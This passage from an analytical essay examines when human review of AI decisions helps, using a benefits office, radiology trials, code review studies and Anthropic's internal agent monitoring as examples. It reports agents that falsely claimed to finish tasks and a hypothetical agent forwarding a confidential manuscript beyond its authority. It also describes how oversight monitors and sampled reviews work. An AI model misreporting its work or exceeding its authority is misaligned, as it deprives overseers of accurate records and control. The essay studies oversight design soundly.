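| 2% | 4 | 2 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 20 | 10 | 5.4 | 15.4 |

She is equally skilled in both rows, but her review nearly doubles the good program's errors and cuts the poor program's by about a quarter. Her review leaves the total number of errors unchanged when *e* = *w* ÷ (*c* + *w*), or about 5.7 per cent. To be useful with the good program, she would have to overturn fewer than two of its 196 right outputs a day, or correct more of its mistakes.

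Her figures would probably change if the program became more accurate, because people defer more to a system that is usually right. If she stopped overriding it, *c* and *w* would both be zero, and the office would be paying for a review that neither improved nor worsened its decisions.

If the office plants only old cases in which the program was wrong, it measures only *c*, and a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error. To learn *w*, the office also needs to plant cases in which the program was right.

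However, the objection is about serious errors, and counting treats all errors alike. If the two errors she corrects are wrongful holds and the six she creates are wrong payments, her review is still worthwhile if a wrongful hold is more than about three times as bad as a wrong payment (5.9 ÷ 2). Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail, where people may be worth involving if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if the machine is more accurate on average. But an office shouldn't assume that its caseworkers catch the worst errors. If she instead corrects wrong payments and creates wrongful holds, her review does even more harm than counting errors would show.

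### Accurate about what?

Supporters of human involvement can reply that accuracy figures measure agreement with a label, which may be wrong or leave out something important. The benefits office would probably test its program on past claims, using earlier officials' decisions as the right answers. If those officials wrongly treated some women in shelters as fraudsters, a program that did the same would score well, and a caseworker who paid the women would appear to be wrong.

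A few wrong labels can reverse the result. In the example with a 2 per cent error rate, the caseworker seems to change six correct outputs a day to wrong ones. Suppose three of those six were really wrongful holds that the old files recorded as fraud. The program then made seven errors, not four. She corrected five, missed two and created three of her own. Her review reduced the day's errors from seven to five, although according to the office's test it nearly doubled them.

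The Swedish trial has a related problem, even though its measurements were much more careful. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have caused symptoms years later, and others might never have done any harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The rise in sensitivity doesn't show how many were of each kind. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis.

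Bad labels are a good reason to distrust a test, but they don't prove that people do better. A caseworker may share the earlier officials' prejudices, in which case the same labels would hide her errors too. The office needs to investigate a sample of claims thoroughly, without relying on the old decisions, and judge both the program and the caseworker by the results. If the program still does better, the bad labels are no reason to keep her in every decision.

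### After the test

A program that did well in a test may do badly elsewhere or later. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in use when researchers tested it independently. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would have ranked the patient with sepsis higher only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

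Equipment can also make a difference. Kalyan Sivasailam, who runs a radiology AI company in Bengaluru, told reporters that India would struggle to repeat the Swedish results because image quality varies so much between its hospitals. Accuracy can also change from one software version to the next. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of the same mammography system on the same examinations. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 per cent for the older one. Both gave it to about 45 per cent of interval cancers.

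Suppose a large landlord went bankrupt and hundreds of honest tenants who claim benefits had to move. The program's error rate might rise from 2 to 10 per cent. Human review, which had been adding errors, would then start to reduce them. But the office might not notice the rise if everyone had stopped reading files.

This is already a concern in medicine. Sánchez reports on an autonomous system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking the images. In a trial of 900 people, it detected 87.2 per cent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without the disease. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that such systems can screen more people when clinicians are removed from them, but they also lose a continual source of feedback.

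The office could get that feedback without anyone reviewing every decision. A caseworker might thoroughly investigate ten randomly chosen claims a day, including some that the program had paid. In a five-day week, she would expect to find one error at the old rate and five at the new one, so the change would probably be clear within a few weeks. That might be too slow for the tenants who lost money in the meantime. Still, the possibility that the error rate will change is a better reason to sample claims regularly and have a quick way to stop the program than to have the caseworker approve all 200 claims.

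### Choosing which cases to hand over

A person who doesn't have the last word on each case can still help decide what the program should aim for, how bad each kind of error is, and which cases it may handle alone. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that complementarity is possible only if people and AI are better at different parts of a task and there is a good way to assign each part to whichever is better at it. Only three experiments in their 2024 analysis assigned separate parts in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results, although the researchers treat this finding as exploratory.

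Suppose the program in the benefits office gets 4 claims in 200 wrong, and three of those errors are among the 40 claims to which it assigns the lowest confidence. If the caseworker reviews only those 40, she has 11 minutes 15 seconds for each, and might correct 80 per cent of the errors she reviews while overturning only 1 per cent of the right outputs. On average, she would correct 2.4 errors and create 0.4, leaving about two, compared with four for the program alone and nearly eight when she hurried through all 200.

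The breast screening trials follow similar logic, and *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviews the same idea for chest X-rays. It finds that AI could handle an average of about 42 per cent of images alone, with a sensitivity of 97.8 per cent.

This approach is weak because a program can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The fraud-risk score for the woman in the shelter is high, so a program that sent only borderline scores to the caseworker would hold her payment without anyone reading her letter. People therefore need to consider the stakes as well as the program's confidence when choosing which cases to decide themselves. An office might require a caseworker to approve every hold, regardless of the program's confidence.

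Handing whole groups of cases to the machine also concedes part of the objection to the principle, because the machine then decides many claims without a person's judgement.

### Giving the machine a role to suit the task

*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) proposes a general method for dividing work between people and AI. The method classifies a task by its complexity and its risk, meaning how much harm an error could do, and then gives the AI one of three roles. An autonomous AI does the task with little human involvement, an assistive AI shares the work with a person, and an adversarial AI challenges a person's decision with objections and alternatives. The last column of the table applies this method to the benefits office.

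| AI's role | Kind of task | Their example | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low risk, simple | Approving a routine request for time off | Paying a straightforward claim |
| Assistive | Intermediate risk, moderately complex | Inspecting infrastructure | Collecting and summarising documents |
| Adversarial | High risk, complex | Giving a second opinion on a diagnosis | Challenging a caseworker's decision to hold a payment |

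People's preferences can override this classification. A parent may want to read a bedtime story even if a machine could read it well, and patients may value a doctor's company even when AI is better at diagnosis. Afroogh and colleagues also separate three powers that a job can combine: starting a task, controlling how it is done and making the final decision. A caseworker could let a program start a fraud check but make the final decision herself.

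Their advice isn't entirely consistent. They write that nothing justifies leaving AI out of a task completely, but also recommend avoiding AI for medium-risk patients whose condition is very uncertain. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test the framework in particular fields.

A bigger problem is that we can't tell from a task's risk and complexity whether people or machines are better at it. Afroogh and colleagues cite the 2024 meta-analysis, in which the relative ability of people and AI affected the results more strongly than the type of task did. If a machine is far better than doctors at a high-risk diagnosis, more patients may die if doctors make the final decision. Afroogh and colleagues reply that people can reduce rare but very harmful errors. That may be true in some fields, but it is a prediction about *c* and *w* for the worst errors that a hospital would have to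 test.

The adversarial role is nevertheless promising for the caseworker, because she forms her own view before she sees the program's response. She might decide to hold a payment after reading the file, and the program could then flag that the claimant has no other income and that nobody has phoned the shelter. It should challenge decisions to pay just as hard. If it objected only when she paid someone, she would soon learn that holding the money was the easier choice.

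## When the system acts faster than anyone can review

When a caseworker decides to hold a payment, a program can challenge that one decision before anyone loses money. An AI agent working on the same claim might take 50 small steps, such as looking up an address, requesting a bank statement and writing to a landlord. If the caseworker spent 20 seconds approving each step, she would need nearly 17 minutes for a claim she could decide in ten by reading the file herself.

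She could instead let the agent work and read a summary every Friday, but by then the letters would have gone out. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that all AI agents present this dilemma. Approving every step removes the benefit of delegating, while reviewing a summary comes too late to prevent the harm.

Their example is an agent that handles correspondence for a researcher who leads a group. It sorts her messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, processing dozens of items an hour. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines. But students often ask at short notice, and their requests compete with long-standing commitments to journalists and collaborators, so students get a disproportionate share of the refusals. The agent also forwards a confidential, unpublished manuscript to several people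 who each have some reason to see it, until it is circulating far more widely than the researcher would allow.

Even if the researcher had had time to approve every step, this might not have helped the students. She would have seen a clash in her diary, agreed to decline the meeting and moved on to the next message. As with biased hiring recommendations, the harm is in the pattern of refusals, which nobody can see by looking at them one at a time.

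### How review changed at one company

Software companies met this problem early because their developers already reviewed one another's work. A colleague normally checks each change a developer submits before the company accepts it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted changes per engineer within a year.

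| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes before, there were about 310 afterwards, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. On the same scale, reviewers commented on about 65 changes, up from 39, but the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

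The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Like a low override rate, an approval without comment doesn't prove carelessness. Reviewers also don't seem to have given AI-written code less scrutiny. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review, and took about 20 per cent longer to be accepted after that review.

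The code didn't get noticeably worse. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people would have caught, or perhaps the skipped human reviews would rarely have caught anything important. Some damage may also take longer to appear. He and colleagues claim only to have found evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since their measures miss defects that nobody has fixed and code that will be hard to maintain. Their study also covered only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its use.

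Evidence from open-source software is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for changes with signs of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But the gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written changes, and it later fell below 30 per cent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most changes made by a person and an AI together closed without an explicit review.

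Having AI review AI-written code saves people's time, but the reviewer may share the writer's blind spots. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. One of them, a telecoms architect, raised this problem. He wanted companies to keep the AI that writes code separate from the AI that checks it, for the same reason that developers shouldn't test their own work. Otherwise, he said, "you test what you implemented and not what you should".

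### A billion decisions in a month

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any area it measured.

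In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and together they made more than a billion decisions. Anthropic would have needed more than 17,000 full-time reviewers to spend ten seconds on each one. It instead uses an automated monitor that checks every action before the agent carries it out. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 that month.

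A separate system reviews what agents have already done. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. At those rates, a person sees between one in a million and one in two million transcripts through this channel. The staff who assign the agents' tasks presumably read some of the results too. But the figures don't show what "a person supervises" involves, or whether anyone supervising a task would notice a harmful step that the monitors had missed.

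Anthropic measured all this itself. Business Today reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. There is also some reason to be wary of Anthropic's assessments of its own automation, since METR (2026), a group that tests AI systems, found that an earlier one didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because of how Anthropic had surveyed its staff. That criticism doesn't apply directly to the September figures, which come from work records. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees. This would let them check such claims.

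### Writing the terms in advance

Baum and colleagues want the person to do most of her work before and after the agent acts. She first writes a normative agenda, which sets out what the agent is for, what it may do and what it should give weight to. The agent follows this agenda and hands certain cases back to her. She then inspects what it did, revises the agenda and lets it continue.

The account builds on the tracking condition of meaningful human control, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Some of these are proximal, or close to a particular action, such as the researcher's existing meeting at three o'clock. Others are distal, such as her commitment to looking after her students, which affects her decisions over months. A self-driving car can brake and change lanes for good proximal reasons while failing to respond to its passenger's plan to arrive safely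 rather than quickly. The agent makes the same mistake when it turns the students away despite the researcher's commitment to them.

A human assistant would learn many of the researcher's distal reasons by working in her department, and she could ask him whether he understood why students mattered. She can't rely on an agent to learn them in this way, so she has to write them down. An agenda has four kinds of content, and hers might include these instructions:

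- **Purposes:** answer routine messages within a day and keep two mornings a week free for research.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** never send unpublished work outside the group.
- **Considerations:** supervising students normally matters more than talking to journalists.
- **Escalation triggers:** ask before declining any student for a second time.

The word "normally" matters because Baum and colleagues treat the agenda as a set of reasons that can outweigh one another. The researcher may usually ignore unexpected press requests, but not one from an old collaborator who now writes for a newspaper. No list could cover every such case, so they don't expect the agenda to be complete. Much of it comes from the researcher's roles, since her university already has rules on confidentiality. She can also test a draft agenda on simulated messages before the agent answers real ones.

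She can learn what she values by inspecting the agent's choices. She may never have considered whether a student's urgent request should come before a funder's deadline until she sees that the agent put the funder first.

Escalation triggers can also catch some of the harm that is visible only when decisions are counted together. Suppose 12 students and 30 other people ask for meetings in a week, and the agent declines 9 of the students and 6 of the others. A summary on Friday would show refusal rates of 75 and 20 per cent, too late for the nine students. A trigger that counted refusals by group could stop the agent at the third student refused, perhaps on Tuesday, but only if someone had thought to count students as a group.

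### Four ways to fail

Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures by where they occur in this cycle. The table applies them to the letter the caseworker's agent sent to the home of the claimant's violent partner.

| Failure | What went wrong with the letter | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda didn't mention unsafe addresses | The person who set the agenda |
| Translation | The agenda ruled out unsafe addresses, but the software couldn't turn this into something the agent could use | The provider of the software |
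| Compliance | The agent had a usable rule and sent the letter anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | Earlier letters had gone to unsafe addresses, and nobody read the record | The person who should have read it, or the provider if the record was unreadable |

Distinguishing translation failures from compliance failures is useful because each needs a different fix. Rewriting the agenda won't help if the agent ignores it. But the office may be unable to tell which failure occurred without the provider's help, and the provider has an interest in blaming the agenda.

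Inspection also depends on an accurate record. Baum and colleagues cite tests of live agents in which some reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. A caseworker who read only the agent's report could inspect every claim in it and still be misled. The surrounding software should keep the record, since it can log each letter sent and its destination.

Even with a perfect record, the office couldn't take the letter back. It could learn from the record and protect the next claimant, but the first would already have been harmed. An office therefore needs a trigger that stops the agent before any step that the office can't undo and that could seriously hurt someone.

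### Answering without being at fault

If the agent harms someone although the agenda was sensible and the researcher inspected its work conscientiously, Baum and colleagues think she still has to answer for it. They call this strict moral answerability. It is "strict" in roughly the sense that lawyers use of offences that a person can commit without intention or negligence. The argument runs as follows:

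1. A role brings a duty to guard against certain kinds of harm, as a driver must guard against collisions.
2. Someone who puts an agent to work fulfils this duty by writing, checking and revising its agenda.
3. She therefore has an opportunity to take precautions against harm of that kind, even if she can't foresee a particular instance.
4. That opportunity makes her answerable when such harm occurs.

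The philosopher David Shoemaker would reject the last step. He holds that a person is answerable only if she had the opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against her conduct, and that nobody has that opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that taking precautions is already a way of responding to those reasons.

Someone who is answerable owes an explanation but doesn't necessarily deserve blame. A student who has lost her supervision meetings can demand an answer from the researcher, even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent declined them. The researcher might justify the refusals, or admit that the agenda was flawed but show that she couldn't reasonably have known. The researcher is open to blame only if she can do neither. The student therefore has someone who must explain what happened, which she wouldn't have if there were a responsibility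 gap, but this doesn't settle who should pay for any damage.

Several people can be fully answerable for the same harm. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that holding the provider more responsible makes the person who used the agent less so. That is reassuring for the claimant but less so for the caseworker, who could become a moral crumple zone, absorbing blame that others share, if hers is the only name the claimant knows. The account covers one person who supervises agents and sets their terms, and it explicitly excludes cases in which an institution does this, as a benefits office might. But by its own reasoning, if managers write the agenda and the caseworker can't change it, the managers had the opportunity to take precautions and owe the claimant an answer.

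Another objection concerns moral luck, which arises when people judge someone by things she couldn't control. Suppose two researchers write identical agendas, but only one receives a message that exposes a flaw. Baum and colleagues accept that their account doesn't remove luck. The researcher now depends on her agenda having anticipated the cases that came up, rather than on the agent having acted well in one instance. They reply that she is answerable for what happens within her role whether or not she is lucky, and that accepting some luck is part of having a role. They also think that allowing excuses keeps bad luck from turning into blame. This is a good reply about blame, since the two researchers were equally careful. But luck still decides which of them has to give an answer, because only one will face an angry colleague.

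### Collaboration or supervision at a distance?

A person who sets terms and then lets an agent work could be its most influential collaborator or a supervisor who is rarely present. The six tests give different results when applied to the agenda than when applied to a single request that the agent handles without escalating.

| Test | The agenda | A single request |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Passes: she forms her view before the agent acts | Fails: she forms no view of it |
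| Sight | Passes if the record is readable and accurate | Only afterwards, if she happens to inspect it |
| Time | As much as her employer allows | None |
| Authority | Passes if she can change the terms | None until it is over |
| Correction | Passes: revising the terms is part of her job | Helps the next person |
| Difference | Large: her terms affect thousands of decisions | Only through the general terms |

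She collaborates on the policy and supervises the cases at a distance. That is enough for much of the researcher's correspondence, because choosing between a Tuesday and a Wednesday meeting doesn't require a person's judgement. But the strongest form of the ethical principle requires a person to judge the particular case when a decision matters in someone's life. Neither a well-written policy nor a well-chosen threshold for the fraud-risk score meets this requirement.

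Escalation can satisfy the principle if the agent hands over every such decision before acting, along with the evidence, and the person has time to consider it. Whether this happens depends largely on what triggers an escalation. If the agent handles 320 messages a day and escalates 5 per cent of them, the researcher has 16 to consider, which takes 48 minutes at three minutes each. If it escalates 30 per cent, she has 96, which take nearly five hours, and she will be tempted to have the agent escalate fewer messages or to stop reading them.

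Some triggers are also much more reliable than others. An agent can follow "Ask before sending an attachment marked confidential" with a simple check, but "Ask if this matters a great deal to the sender" relies on the agent to recognise the cases it is most likely to misjudge. An office should use simple triggers where it can, even if they produce some unnecessary questions.

An office could also write an impressive agenda, file inspection reports every month and change nothing. Baum and colleagues call this the illusion of control. They admit that their account can't prevent it, but reply that it makes the illusion easier to identify, because a real agenda contains reasons rather than boxes to tick, a real inspection compares what the agent did with those reasons, and someone remains answerable even if the paperwork is in order. Somebody still has to check, and an inspector who reads hundreds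 of uneventful records may stop paying close attention, so the office should plant errors in these records too.

### From taking part to monitoring

Nearly all the practitioners Bosch and colleagues interviewed described a human in the loop as today's normal arrangement, and a bank required one for every AI system. But many expected a move to a human on the loop, with people stepping back from individual decisions. A consultant on underwater vehicles thought people should always be in the loop at the start, and that companies could "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. An architect of defence surveillance systems said that national law, not technology, kept people responsible for lethal decisions, and he expected the law to change quickly in a war.

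None of the 18 interviewees described an organisation that already worked the way Baum and colleagues propose, with people setting aims, limits and rules for exceptions and the AI working with little supervision. The sample is also small and drawn partly from the researchers' own contacts, so it can't show how common it is to expect people to step back. Even a widespread expectation would not be evidence that people should do so.

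If they do, the principle would require a benefits office to keep a person in the loop for decisions that could seriously harm a claimant, such as a hold, and to let the caseworker help write and revise the agents' terms. The office would also need better evidence than growing confidence, because a year without reported mistakes may only mean that nobody noticed them.

The office would also have to limit how fast its agents work. If a caseworker has 200 minutes a day for inspection and needs ten for each claim, she can inspect 20. An office that wants her to inspect one claim in 20 could let its agents handle 400 a day, but would need a second inspector before it let them handle 800. The software company instead let output grow and then reduced the share that people reviewed. He and his colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the amount and depth of review as well as for output,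 and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer.

Someone must also still be able to check the work. One practitioner told Bosch and colleagues that AI made senior engineers more productive, while junior ones didn't understand the systems well enough to check its output. If the office stops training new caseworkers because agents do the routine claims, it may eventually have nobody who can tell a bad letter from a good one.

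Baum and colleagues add that the software must be able to hold an agenda made of reasons, keep a record that a person can use, and apply revisions promptly and reliably. They think the evidence suggests that current systems don't fully meet these requirements. They conclude that if a high-risk system needs this kind of oversight but can't yet have it, organisations should wait to use it.

Waiting for review can also harm claimants, who may need their documents collected quickly. The benefits office could shorten the delay by giving the agent less power. The agent could search the office's own records and draft letters, but the software would let it send them only to addresses that claimants had confirmed as safe. The caseworker would check letters to any other address against the claimant's history before they were sent. She would have far fewer than 50 steps to approve, including the letter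 to the violent partner.
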